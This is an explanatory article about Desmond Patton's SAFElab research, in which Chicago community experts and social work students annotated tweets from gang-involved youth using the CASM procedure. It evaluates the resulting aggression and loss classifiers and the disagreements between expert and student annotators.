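# Desmond Upton Patton's community expert annotators and the Contextual Analysis of Social Media method

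## Patton's project and the Chicago residents hired to interpret tweets

Desmond Upton Patton is an American scholar of social work who studies how young people write about grief, threats and violence on social media. After he joined Columbia University in 2015, he and a group of computer scientists there set out to build software to identify tweets expressing aggression or loss among young people connected with Chicago gangs. Because the tweets were hard for outsiders to understand, the team hired community experts, people with first-hand knowledge of the neighborhoods, to explain them.

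Patton earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 2012 and taught at the University of Michigan before Columbia. According to Columbia News' *Social Scientist Desmond Patton Studies Inner City Violence*, he turned to social media after young men he was following in his research told him about a Twitter war between two Chicago rappers that ended in a death. In *Can AI Reduce Gang Violence or Cause More Harm?*, Patton (2018) described his research group, SAFElab, as bringing together social workers, computer scientists, formerly incarcerated people and community members. The computer scientists included Kathleen McKeown and Owen Rambow, who work on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

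Patton now holds a chair in communication at the University of Pennsylvania, with a joint appointment in social policy, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Desmond Patton*. He still directs SAFElab, and Tech Policy Press' *Desmond Patton* lists him as an adviser to Spotify, TikTok and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. He continues to emphasize context and lived experience. Asked about chatbots and mental health in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Chatbots and Youth Mental Health*, he said that "context is not extra. Context is the work." On a Brookings Institution podcast, Turner Lee, Porter and colleagues' *Bans on screen time will uniquely affect students of color* (2026), he credited parents with "lived expertise" about their own children and said that the company safety meetings he attends consistently lack concrete cases of how AI affects Black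 and brown young people.

Who should supply the context is less settled. Moser (2025), in *Centering joy in AI development and implementation*, describes a framework that Patton wrote with McKeown and others, under which AI teams would include academic social scientists such as sociologists, anthropologists and linguists. The Harlem residents in the study behind the framework took part as users of a test platform, where they and a group of students wrote 949 posts. In the Chicago years Patton placed more emphasis on hiring residents and acting on their criticism, though he admitted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Needs Social Workers and “non-tech” Folks* (2019) that "we don't always get it right."

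### The tweets and what the team wanted from them

The data grew out of the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, who came from Woodlawn, on Chicago's South Side. Her father died in a shooting before her first birthday, and at about 14 she joined a local gang faction. Patton, Lane and colleagues (2016) recount in *Gang violence on the digital street* that she posted more than 27,000 tweets between December 2011 and April 11, 2014, when she was shot dead at 17. Two weeks before her death, a Chicago police officer had killed one of her friends. She mourned him on Twitter and then vowed revenge, and this sequence shaped the whole project.

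Barnes's reputation as a killer rests on rumor, and the sources disagree about the number of victims. *What Social Media Posts Can Tell Us about Gang Violence* (WTTW News, 2018) reports two alleged killings. The case study by Patton and Lane's team repeats a rumor of up to 20 people killed or shot. *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* (Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2016) puts the number at nine and presents it as fact.

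Blevins and colleagues worked with 820 tweets by Barnes and the people she talked to. In February 2017 the team collected a larger set, the last 200 tweets of each of 279 users. It found most of them by snowball sampling, in which one participant leads to the next, a method sociologists use for hard-to-reach groups. The researchers began with Barnes and the 14 accounts most often in contact with her, then followed clues from account to account until they had 214 more. Chang, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) that the other 65 were followers of Barnes who ranked highest on a measure borrowed from a census of Islamic State accounts on Twitter. Everyone in the sample had hinted online at some tie to a Chicago gang or crew. Such hints can be posturing, so "gang-involved" in these studies describes how people presented themselves.

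The intended users were violence outreach workers, who try to talk young people out of retaliation. Some already searched social media by hand, but there were far too many posts to get through. A program that filtered out irrelevant posts would leave them time for the few that needed a visit or phone call. Patton told WTTW News that he wanted to build such a program into an app for counselors and community groups. The team would share its data and methods with such groups but not with the police.

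The case for acting quickly came from a statistical study of 2,256 tweets. In *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018) found 13% more aggressive tweets than expected on the day after a tweet about loss and 21% more two days after, with no detectable rise from the third day on. They saw this as a brief opportunity for grief counseling. However, the result covers aggression only in tweets, and only 25 of the 235 users moved from loss to aggression in the data. Blevins and colleagues left for later work the question of how closely aggression on Twitter tracks aggression on the street.

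### How a program learns to label a tweet

Annotation means attaching labels or explanations to data, in this case tweets, so that software can learn from them. The team used three labels for text. *Aggression* covered insults, threats, mentions of physical violence and the wish for revenge. *Loss* covered grief, trauma, sadness and any mention of a death or an incarceration. Everything else was *other*. The labeled tweets are the training data for a classifier, a program that finds patterns in them, such as a word that appears mostly in threats, and uses them to label new tweets.

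Researchers keep some labeled tweets out of training and test the classifier on them by comparing its labels with the human ones. The human labels are therefore used both to train the classifier and to decide which answers are correct. If annotators mistake the same lyric for a threat in the training and test sets, the classifier can repeat their mistake and be marked correct.

Simple accuracy is a poor measure here because aggression is rare. In the set of 4,936 labeled tweets that Chang and colleagues used, 329 were aggressive and 3,873 were *other*. A program that called every tweet *other* would be right 78% of the time and would never find a threat. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged posts that the program flagged correctly, and recall, the share of true cases that it found. F1 combines the two:

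F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of the classifiers that Blevins and colleagues tested had a precision of 0.525, a recall of 0.600 and an F1 of 0.56 for aggression. A classifier would have these rates if it flagged 40 tweets as aggressive, 21 of them correctly, and missed 14 of the 35 tweets that were aggressive.

Missing a relevant post is worse than raising a false alarm, because an outreach worker can discard a false alarm in seconds but cannot respond to a post they never see. For that reason Blevins and colleagues preferred a two-stage version with a reported recall above 0.9 and a precision below 0.5. That recall figure is too high for the system as a whole, because the first stage lets through only 80% of the aggressive and grieving tweets and the second stage cannot recover the rest.

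### Hiring the experts

Blevins and colleagues found that Wiktionary had entries for about half of the nonstandard words in the corpus, and that fewer than half of those definitions were correct. The computer scientists' own guesses were often wrong too, so the team turned to local residents. In *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*, Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016) describe two young men from a Chicago neighborhood with high rates of violence who "translated" about 800 tweets, noting their first reaction, the tone and the meaning of the slang.

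Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, give the fullest account of the hiring. Their two experts were young men, one Black and one Latino, who had both formerly been in gangs. (Blevins and colleagues describe two African American 18-year-olds, so either the project hired more than one pair in its early years or the papers describe the same pair inconsistently.) The team recruited the two men through a Chicago violence prevention organization. Its executive director, a social worker, chose them for their past gang involvement, exposure to violence and willingness to do the work. Both had just finished a prevention program and were rebuilding their lives, and one had recently moved to another neighborhood. Columbia's School of Social Work formally employed them and gave them tablets and keyboards. A social worker with eight years' experience in youth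 development trained them in Chicago.

Training was unexpectedly difficult at first because the two young men did not think they knew anything special. They saw their understanding of names, signs and streets as a set of half-conscious choices for getting around safely. Since they could not tell which parts a researcher wouldn't know, they left vital things out of their explanations. The team had them annotate tweets alongside people who did not know the neighborhoods, whose confusion could help show what was not common knowledge. The two men got a practice set, and then the real one, only after they recognized their knowledge as expertise.

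The residents began with 185 tweets, working remotely in a password-protected spreadsheet. For each tweet, they wrote down what it meant, what purpose its emojis and hashtags served, and which offline events lay behind it. One person tweeted that informing on someone is useless because release comes eventually. The expert who read the tweet explained that its author was talking about being caught in a crime, which the tweet never mentions, and that the emoji showed he had been locked up himself and had kept quiet.

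Frey and colleagues sort such contributions into seven kinds. Two are the local meanings of words and the local meanings of emojis, such as clapping hands for a shooting. A third is recognizing song lyrics, including those of musicians little known outside Chicago. A fourth is interpreting behavioral cues in photographs, where a hand sign thrown up shows support for a gang and the same sign thrown down shows contempt. The other three are knowledge of people, such as whether a name belongs to someone recently killed; knowledge of places, since locals can tell from a landmark where a party is; and knowledge of the gangs themselves, above all who is at odds with whom and what each side did to cause it.

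Some of what the experts know, such as slang and emoji use, stays useful once a student has learned it. After reading the experts' notes, one student annotator worked out a tweet that neither expert had interpreted. Emojis replaced three of its words, including "clapped" (shot), and the phrase "no lacking" was a warning not to be caught unarmed. Knowledge of feuds and deaths goes out of date much faster, so the experts stayed on to answer questions as they came up, long after their general readings had stopped producing much new information.

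### Two tweets that mislead in opposite directions

One tweet in the corpus contains the phrases "aint kill yo mans" and "ion kno ya homie." Read literally, the author is denying that they killed someone or knew the victim. The tweet seems to refer to a real death, so *aggression* is a reasonable label. The experts recognized the lines as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Since nothing else suggested a conflict, the author was probably quoting a song they liked, and the tweet belongs under *other*.

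In another tweet, the author is "Jay Smokin" and thinking about someone called DMoney. "Jay" here is marijuana, named after a rival gang member whom the author had allegedly killed. The name insults his gang and boasts about the killing, and other tweets from the same account repeat the joke. The author was also grieving for DMoney, a friend whom the Chicago police had shot dead. An outsider would see only a person smoking marijuana and missing a friend.

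Chang and colleagues include among their examples a tweet, labeled *aggression*, whose author is "smokin on" a DMoney. If this is the same man, his name marks grief in one tweet and an insult in the other. A reader can tell them apart only by knowing which side each author was on, which a dictionary of slang would not show.

The lyric produces a false alarm, which lowers precision, and the marijuana insult produces a miss, which lowers recall. Context can therefore remove the label *aggression* from a tweet or add it. Frey and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not count how many of the 185 readings changed a label, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

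### The part-of-speech tagger

Frey and colleagues give only one number for the value of the experts' work, the accuracy of a part-of-speech tagger, which is a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The classifier used those labels as clues. They say that the experts' interpretations informed their tagger, and that it labeled 89.8% of words correctly, compared with 81.5% for a general Twitter tagger from Carnegie Mellon University.

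Details in Blevins and colleagues' paper make the gain harder to credit to the experts. The 89.8% is a result on the development set, the tweets that researchers use to compare versions of a program while they build it, and these came from the same weeks as the training tweets. On the separate test set, the new tagger's lead was smaller, at 81.5% against 78.0%. The team also trained the new tagger on 616 tweets from the local corpus as well as about 1,800 general ones, which gave it an advantage unrelated to interpretation. Trained on the local tweets alone, it reached 88.1% on the development set. The people who tagged those tweets by hand were often unfamiliar with the language. One read "stony spot" as an ordinary phrase and another took it for the name of a place, a question a resident could have answered. The team reports no comparison between taggers built with and without the experts'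 readings, which would be needed to isolate what the experts added.

### Who labeled what

Master of Social Work students labeled most of the text tweets, so the community experts had a smaller part in the labeling than the phrase "community-informed" may suggest. The students first studied the experts' interpretations, local news, videos and gang territories, and practiced on 100 posts and 20 accounts. They also learned the team's procedure, Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM), in which an annotator interprets a post before and after researching its context. Each student then labeled 100 tweets a week, and two students labeled each tweet. When they disagreed, a community expert or a senior member of SAFElab chose between their interpretations.

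In the image study *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018), unlike in the other classifier papers, two students and two community experts labeled every post.

| Study | Posts | Who labeled them | What residents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blevins and colleagues | 820 tweets | Social work team | Interpreted 718 tweets and joined coding meetings by phone |
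| Frey and colleagues | Tweets from the 279 users | Two students per tweet | Interpreted 185 tweets, labeled random samples, settled disagreements |
| Chang and colleagues | 4,936 tweets | Social work researchers | Explained slang and helped settle disagreements |
| Blandfort and colleagues | 1,851 tweets with images | Two students and two residents per tweet | Labeled every post |

Residents also sorted posts in studies that did not aim to build a classifier. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard institute that studies the internet, summarizes an interview-style study in which formerly gang-involved young people interpreted and categorized possible threats. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) examines where domain experts and graduate student annotators disagreed.

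The term "domain expert" varies in meaning across these papers. Frey and colleagues use it for the two formerly gang-involved men. In the summary of the image study, the people with "domain expertise in gang violence" are social work researchers, but a few pages later the domain experts are Black and Latino men and women who live in the neighborhoods and have ties to violence prevention programs. That later description does not mention former gang membership. Chang and colleagues call the residents consultants, and the 2016 papers call them research assistants. References to experts labeling or checking the data may therefore mean professors, neighborhood residents or people who used to be in a gang.

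Frey and colleagues acknowledge that they had two experts, each with his own relation to his neighborhood and its gangs, and suggest that focus groups might represent the community better. They also note that all the posts came from Twitter, and that the method kept changing. The changes made it hard to retrain the experts on new tasks, and the team may have lost some of the experts' knowledge as a result.

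The experts sometimes contradicted each other. Frey and colleagues welcome this because they doubt that a post has one right meaning and want several perspectives on it. But their classifier needed one label per tweet, so when readings differed, someone had to choose one, usually from two that students had written.

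## How CASM labels a post and how the labels were tested

CASM grew out of an earlier procedure, the Digital Urban Violence Analysis Approach (DUVAA), which the team used on about 800 tweets by Barnes and her contacts. After two Chicago residents translated the tweets, a social work professor and two students used a random sample of 50 to draw up 26 codes, including aggression, grief, threats and talk about money. For each post they had coded as aggression or threat, they then asked why the author had written it.

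In their 2016 paper, Patton and colleagues break that question into six steps. The annotator first looks for a precipitating event, such as a killing or a dispute over territory, and then studies the author's profile. Next, the annotator reads the content of the tweet, including names, crews and hashtags, and checks the replies, mentions and punctuation for further clues. The annotator then judges the tone, since the tweet may be a joke or a lyric, and finally looks for the trigger event, the point at which a conversation turned threatening. Patton, McGregor and Frey (2018) give a slightly different list in *The Digital Urban Violence Analysis Approach (DUVAA)*, with a separate step for names, affiliations and hashtags.

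The team recoded the tweets using what it had learned and merged the 26 codes into aggression, grief and other. Two students coded the test set, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.62, which the team called moderate. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

The close reading started from posts that already looked aggressive, so DUVAA was better suited to explaining threats than to finding hidden ones. The tweet about smoking "Jay," which looks harmless to an outsider, would not have been reviewed again until the recoding.

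Blandfort and colleagues added a baseline reading to DUVAA, in which annotators' first impressions of a post expose their bias, and had community experts reconcile and validate the final labels. They don't call the result CASM. *Contextual Analysis of Social Media* by Patton, Frey and colleagues (2020), which introduced CASM, doesn't mention DUVAA, but its procedure includes both changes.

Both ideas were already partly in place in 2016, when the two residents wrote down their first reactions and joined the coding meetings. Under the revised procedure, the students had to record their own assumptions too, and residents, who had begun as translators, also made the final decision on labels.

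### Training the students

Each student observed the 20 practice accounts for a week, labeled the 100 practice posts, and then received feedback on the labels. Observing the same accounts for a week gives a newcomer some sense of how each person normally talks. Without that, it is hard to tell whether a rude post reflects a change of mood or is normal for that person.

After training, according to Blandfort and colleagues, an expert annotator reviewed each student's interpretations and labels every week, then met with the whole group to correct recurring mistakes and pass on what the residents had explained. The team built a web platform for the labeling, called VATAS, which Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2020) describe as highly customizable and able to run on a private, secure server.

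Weekly review catches errors early, but it also makes the students label posts more alike. Two students may agree on a label because they learned the same mistaken reading from their reviewer. High agreement among students is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, which is one reason the residents' check at the end matters.

### One post through the five steps

Patton and Frey's team illustrate CASM with an image of a person pointing a gun, which turns out to be a joke.

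The annotator first writes a baseline interpretation, which records what the post seems to mean before any research. An outsider would probably write that the gun picture is a threat. People easily forget what they assumed once they know more, so the written note lets the annotator examine that assumption later.

The second step, examining the context, takes the most work. The annotator rereads the post, looks up unfamiliar references on the web, finds out who the author is and reads the author's last 20 posts. The annotator then considers the author's peers, any offline events the post may refer to, how widely it spread and what people replied. With the gun picture, laughing replies from friends and no sign of a recent dispute would suggest a joke, while a rival's name in the caption and a funeral two days earlier would suggest that the post was serious.

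Some of the evidence for a label is in the post's image. Blandfort and colleagues often found photographs of people holding a handgun by its extended clip. This puzzled the computer scientists on the team until they learned that an extended clip is a status symbol in this community and that people hold the gun that way to show it off. A gun in a picture can be a boast, a prop or a threat, but an object detector would mark all three as "handgun."

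In the third step, the annotator reassesses the baseline note. The person with the gun is joking, so the first reading was wrong, and the annotator can now ask what caused the mistake. The annotator does not choose a label until the fourth step. A joke that contains no insult or threat does not meet the team's definition of *aggression*, and its text label would be *other*.

In the fifth step, community validation and reconciliation, community experts check the interpretation and the team settles any disagreement between annotators. A resident who knew the people in the picture could confirm that it was a joke, or point out that the supposed friend belonged to a rival group.

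This process is slow. A student who labeled 100 tweets a week, each by a different author, would have to read as many as 2,000 earlier posts for the second step alone. CASM can produce a few thousand careful labels, and the team planned to use a classifier to extend them to posts nobody had time to research.

### The classifier test

For the test in the 2020 paper, Patton and Frey's team used a support vector machine, the same type of classifier that Blevins and colleagues had used. The program first turns each tweet into a long list of numbers, *x*, with an entry for each clue, such as whether a certain word or pair of words appears. During training it gives each clue a weight. To label a new tweet, it computes a score:

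score = w · x + b

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the dot means the program multiplies each clue by its weight and adds up the results. Whether the score is above or below zero determines which side of a boundary the tweet falls on. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, and a support vector machine chooses the one with the widest gap between itself and the nearest examples. Since real tweets rarely separate cleanly, the method allows some examples on the wrong side but applies a penalty for them. With three labels, the program usually computes a score for each and picks the label with the highest score.

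The weights show what such a program has learned. In the image study by Blandfort and colleagues, the clues with the most weight for *loss* included "free" (as in wishing someone free from prison) and "miss." For *aggression*, they included a middle-finger emoji, "opps" (rivals) and "2017." Since a year is not a threat, its weight probably reflects which tweets happened to be in the sample.

Patton and Frey's team trained one version of the classifier on tweets labeled with CASM and a second version on other tweets with distant labels, which a program assigns when a post contains a chosen word or emoji. The version trained on CASM labels reached a macro F1 of 64.26 out of 100, and the version trained on distant labels reached 52.00. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare label *aggression* counts as much as the common label *other*. A program that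 labeled every tweet *other* would score about 29 on the dataset that Chang and colleagues used.

On aggression alone, the F1 was 35.56 with CASM labels and 21.71 with distant labels. The CASM version had a precision of 50% and a recall of 27.59%. Suppose an outreach worker ran it on 1,000 posts. At the rate in Chang's data, about 67 of them would be aggressive. The program would flag about 36 posts, of which about 18 would be aggressive and 18 would be false alarms, and it would miss the other 49 aggressive posts.

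That is clearly better than keywords but still a poor tool for the team's purpose. An outreach worker who relied on the flags would miss almost three-quarters of the aggressive posts. The scores may also be unstable, because the test set may have been small. If it contained 29 aggressive tweets and the system flagged 16 tweets, 8 of them correctly, the precision and recall would exactly match the reported figures. If the test set was that small, two more correct flags would have raised recall to about 34%.

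### The comparison the team did not make

Patton and Frey's team took the gap between the two versions as a sign that CASM labels contain information that content-only methods miss. The gap could have other explanations, because the versions differed in several ways. People with access to context labeled one training set, a keyword rule without context labeled the other, and the two sets contained different tweets. Careful human labels made without context might also have beaten the keyword rule, perhaps by nearly as much.

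Another problem is that the tweets in the test set had CASM labels, and only one of the two versions had been trained on CASM labels. The test therefore cannot show that those labels are right. It also cannot show what the community experts contributed, because the team did not train a version on labels that students had made after researching the context but that residents had not checked.

A fairer test would have the same annotators label the same tweets with and without context. *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people put links in social media posts, made a similar comparison. Agreement among its annotators was low at first, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.216. When the researchers added a sample of the surrounding thread, the labels became more accurate, as measured against the researchers' own labels. Labeling someone's reason for sharing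 a link is very different from labeling a gang threat, but the design separates the effect of context from the effect of using people.

CASM produces much of the material for such a test. In the first step, annotators record what they think of a post before seeing any context, and in the fourth they record the label they chose afterward. Converting the first notes into labels would show how often context changed the label and in which direction. The team could then train one classifier on each set of labels and ask residents who had seen neither set to judge the output.

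### Giving the classifier context

A classifier can lack the context that an annotator used to label a tweet. The annotator had read the author's earlier posts and the replies, but the classifier gets only the tweet. If the tweet mentions DMoney, its text alone does not show which side the author is on.

Chang and colleagues tried to close this gap in 2018 by giving the classifier itself context. According to the 2020 paper, CASM produced the labels for their 4,936 tweets. The paper reports 5,808 tweets in its own dataset, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

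The researchers' main classifier was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over a tweet one or two words at a time and learns which combinations matter. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, calculated from the words that usually appear around it, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. The researchers computed these lists from about a million unlabeled tweets by the 279 users and compared them with lists learned from other data.

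The classifier scored a macro F1 of 67.2 with representations built from the community's own tweets. It scored 61.2 when they were built from a general corpus of 1.1 million tweets in African American English, and 62.5 when they were built from tweets from the part of Chicago's South Side where these gangs are based. The last two scores were slightly below the 62.9 it reached when it started from random numbers. With the community's representations, it recognized a tweet in which "thirsty" meant eager to kill someone, which it missed with representations from general Twitter data.

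This is good evidence that neither a dialect nor a neighborhood is specific enough to represent this group of people. It is weaker evidence about slang itself, because the million tweets came from the same network as the labeled ones. The representations therefore also captured that network's nicknames, hashtags and references to its dead. Part of the gain may come from these details about particular users, and Chang and colleagues left tests on other gangs' tweets to future work.

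They then added three kinds of context. The first was an average of the author's tweets over the previous 90 days, to represent what the author had been writing about. A tweet *t* days old had a weight of 2^(−t/22.5), so a tweet from about three weeks earlier counted half as much as one from the same day.

A second measure tracked the author's recent mood. The annotators listed 29 words they associated with aggression and 40 they associated with loss, and a program used similarities between words to extend the two lists into scores for the whole vocabulary. The researchers added up these scores over the author's last two days of tweets. Two days worked best of the periods they tried, which fits the team's finding that aggressive tweets increase for two days after a loss.

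The last kind of context was the author's relationship with anyone the tweet mentioned or retweeted, represented by an average of all the tweets that had involved both of them.

| Classifier | Aggression precision | Aggression recall | Aggression F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with hand-built slang resources | 36.4 | 31.3 | 33.7 | 65.3 |
| Support vector machine with community word representations | 32.4 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 64.8 |
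| The same, with context | 35.0 | 43.7 | 38.8 | 66.6 |
| Neural network with community word representations | 35.7 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 67.9 |
| The same, with context | 38.3 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 69.8 |

(The neural network without context scores 67.9 here and 67.2 above because the researchers trained five copies for this comparison and let them vote.)

Context raised the neural network's macro F1 from 67.9 to 69.8, and the improvement was statistically significant for all three labels. In a set of 1,000 posts, 67 of them aggressive, the network would find about 31 of the aggressive posts with context, three or four more than without it, and would wrongly flag about 50 others either way. It labeled the tweet about smoking on DMoney correctly only when it had context. Even with context, it missed a hashtag that joined "free" to the name of a jailed friend, because it treated the hashtag as one unknown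 word.

Context had a modest effect, but this comparison isolates it better than the one in the 2020 paper, because it changed only the context and kept the same labels, tweets and type of classifier. The classifier also received much less context than an annotator sees. An average of 90 days of tweets can suggest whose side someone is on, but it doesn't include the news that a friend was shot that morning. Overall scores like these also did not reveal the serious bias that the classifier had learned.

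Pictures also provide context. In the image study, Blandfort and colleagues measured average precision, which summarizes a classifier's precision across all levels of strictness. Averaged over the three labels, it was 0.60 with text and images together, 0.51 with text alone and 0.49 with images alone. For aggression, though, images alone did best, at 0.55, and adding the text did not help. The program detected a middle finger or a handgun more easily than a coded insult.

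### Uses since 2020

The work that most clearly builds on CASM comes from Patton's own group, SAFElab. His biography at Tech Policy Press describes CASM as a framework for bringing culture, context and inclusion into machine learning and computer vision, but SAFElab has since used much the same routine to train people. Its web tool InterpretMe puts teachers, journalists and police officers in a fictional situation where they come across a young person's worrying post. They look through the young person's earlier posts, ask friends about them, decide what to do and then reflect on their reasoning. Young people at a community justice center in Brooklyn, who had interpreted posts for the team, supplied the local knowledge for the tool.

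According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Young People Make Threats on Social Media, Do They Mean It?*, SAFElab tested the tool on 60 teachers, 50 journalists and 30 law enforcement officials, and bias scores fell in all three groups. In *Interpetme*, Mathiyazhagan and Patton (2025) conclude from surveys before and after training that the simulations reduce racial bias and misinterpretation. But they mention no control group, and people who have just finished a course on bias may simply know which answers sound better. The results also do not show whether the training changes how participants later read real posts.

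The lab also planned to add machine learning to InterpretMe and suggested that its Chicago model could be expanded to include context from any area. Chang's results suggest that this would take a lot of work. If tweets from the same part of Chicago were no substitute for the community's own, a version for Brooklyn would need tweets from the community there and residents to explain them.

Research on language models has adopted the authority CASM gives to insiders, but not its five steps. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of AI that detects emotion in text, used 875 tweets, half of them heavy in African American dialect. Only the three annotators who were African American speakers of the dialect determined the labels for that half. The study calls these labels "silver" rather than gold because so few people cannot speak for a whole community. *Evaluation of African American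 Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) compared how GPT models handled texts in African American Language and mainstream English versions of the same texts. Four speakers of African American Language, one of them a social work scientist, wrote the mainstream English versions.

No one appears to have published a test of a large language model against CASM labels. Such a model could process the full text of an author's last 20 posts and the replies, whereas Chang's network received only averages. It would still lack any knowledge residents have that nobody has written down.

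Tweets are harder to collect now than in 2017, when the team could download them for free, because Twitter, now X, ended free bulk access for researchers in 2023. Annotators can still follow CASM's steps, since anyone with an account can open a public profile and read 20 posts and their replies. Collecting a million tweets to learn a community's vocabulary is much harder, and so is checking the old results. Chang and colleagues offered other researchers only the tweets' identification numbers, which are of little use without a way to retrieve the text, and any tweets that users have since deleted are gone. Asking users for permission avoids the platform's limits, but when the Chicago team tried to get consent from the young people in its sample, none replied.

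## Where community experts and graduate students disagreed

The labels from the image study allow a direct comparison between community experts and graduate students, whereas the classifier tests could not isolate what the experts contributed. Two experts and two students had labeled the same tweets, and in 2019 Patton and colleagues compared their answers. The experts saw far more aggression than the students.

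### Two experts and two students

The 1,851 tweets all contained images and came from 173 users in Barnes's network. The team left out retweets and kept at most 20 tweets per user so the busiest accounts would not dominate. For each tweet, an annotator decided yes or no on each of three codes: aggression, loss and substance use.

A Chicago violence prevention organization chose these experts, a Black man in his early twenties from the community and a Black woman in her late twenties who was one of its outreach workers. They were not the two formerly gang-involved men whom Frey and colleagues describe. Both students were women in their early twenties, one Black and one white.

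The students went through the team's full training and used CASM. The experts learned only how to use the software and what the project was for. The team gave them no definitions of the three codes because it wanted to learn from the experts what aggression, loss and substance use looked like in their community.

A researcher then interviewed each expert for 30 to 45 minutes on 40 tweets. Half of these were the same for both experts, so the interviews covered 60 tweets in total, about a tenth of the disagreements. For each tweet, either one expert had given a label that nobody else gave, or the two experts had agreed with each other but not with the students. The students had regular check-ins with the team but no equivalent interviews.

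### The size of the gap

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets marked by student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Tweets marked by student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Tweets marked by expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Tweets marked by expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Correlation between the students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
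| Correlation between the two pairs | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Even the community expert who marked less aggression marked almost three times as much as either graduate student. The four annotators were much closer on loss and substance use.

To compare the pairs, the team merged each pair's labels. The percentages fit a rule under which a tweet counted as aggressive if either member of the pair had marked it. On that basis the pairs conflicted on 19.0% of tweets, or about 350. The team scored each conflict +1 if only the experts saw aggression and −1 if only the students did, and the average, which it called the annotator bias, was +0.9. If *p* is the share of conflicts in which only the experts saw aggression, then:

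p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 = 0.9, so p = 0.95

In about 330 of the 350 conflicts, only the experts saw aggression. But merging the two experts' labels makes them look more united than they were. The published percentages imply that both experts marked the same tweet as aggressive only about 190 times, so in at least 140 of those conflicts one expert disagreed with all three other annotators. Counting a tweet as aggressive only when both members of a group marked it would still have left a gap between the groups, because both students marked the same tweet as aggressive only about 20 times.

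The table lists Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two sets of ratings match in rank order. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. Yes-or-no labels have only two ranks, so here the coefficient shows how much more often two annotators mark the same tweets than they would by chance.

The students conflicted with each other on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the experts, but mostly because they both left the aggression box blank. Their 0.23 on aggression is low because they rarely agreed on which tweets were aggressive. Of the roughly 124 tweets that at least one student marked as aggressive, they agreed on about 20. The experts agreed on about 190 of the 436 that at least one of them marked.

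When a label is rare, annotators often agree on most texts but still score low on measures that correct for chance agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students label texts from 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The students agreed on more than 85% of the texts in those four studies, but their chance-corrected score was below 0.45.

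### Hand signs, prison cards and joints

In the interviews, the experts explained many of their labels by pointing to things they had recognized. One, who had labeled a picture *loss*, identified the handmade card in it as the kind people make in prison and send home. Both said a house with a line of people outside was a place that sold drugs. They also immediately recognized the faces in a drawing as well-known local rappers who had all died by violence.

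These examples do little to explain the gap in aggression, since they concern loss and drugs, on which the pairs mostly agreed. Hand gestures appeared in about 240 of the 350 conflicts over aggression. The pairs disagreed on 42% of the 572 tweets that showed a hand gesture and on less than 9% of the rest. The experts could tell whether a gang sign showed support or contempt.

Hand gestures did not make either student significantly more likely to mark aggression, and they did not increase disagreement between the two. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-expert annotators would probably not have exposed the problem. The students did disagree on 37% of the tweets that showed a handgun, which any outsider can recognize.

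The students sometimes marked things the experts did not. When a picture showed a joint, the pairs disagreed about substance use about a quarter of the time, and in about 95% of those disagreements only the students had marked it. Blandfort and colleagues add that students took raised middle fingers as disrespectful, while the experts considered them neutral.

### Why the experts saw more aggression

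Patton and colleagues suggest that the two experts may have labeled cautiously because a missed threat could be lethal to someone they know, and that the two students may have played down aggression to avoid reinforcing stereotypes about communities of color.

Neither motive fits the labels very well. Caution should have made the experts quicker to see aggression in general, but they dismissed the middle fingers. In interviews, they talked mainly about places, people and hand signs they recognized, not danger. Fear of stereotyping should have made the students hesitate to label drug use too, but they were quicker than the experts to label a joint. The students may have thought it much worse to call a young person violent than to note some marijuana, though.

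The missing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Strictly speaking, a picture of someone showing their own gang's sign does not meet the team's definition of aggression, but an expert without that definition could reasonably mark it as aggression because the sign might provoke rivals. The team's definition of substance use included images that show marijuana, so the students were following it when they marked a joint. In these cases the pairs may have understood the picture in the same way and disagreed about what the label covered. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among their three human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

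Speed is another possible cause. The experts labeled the whole dataset in 48 hours on average. An expert working eight hours a day for two days would have had about half a minute per tweet. This pace and the experts' admission that they sometimes selected the wrong code by accident suggest that some labels are errors. But accidental clicks would not cluster around hand gestures, and they would lower the correlation between the experts' labels, which was higher than the correlation between the students'.

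The main limitation of the comparison is that it involved only two experts and two students. The second expert marked one and a half times as many tweets as the first, and the two disagreed on 13.4% of all tweets. Hand gestures appeared in about two-thirds of those disagreements, so local knowledge did not settle what a gesture meant. The team's confidence intervals for the experts and students do not overlap, but they account only for the number of tweets, not for whether two other experts or two other students would have labeled them the same way.

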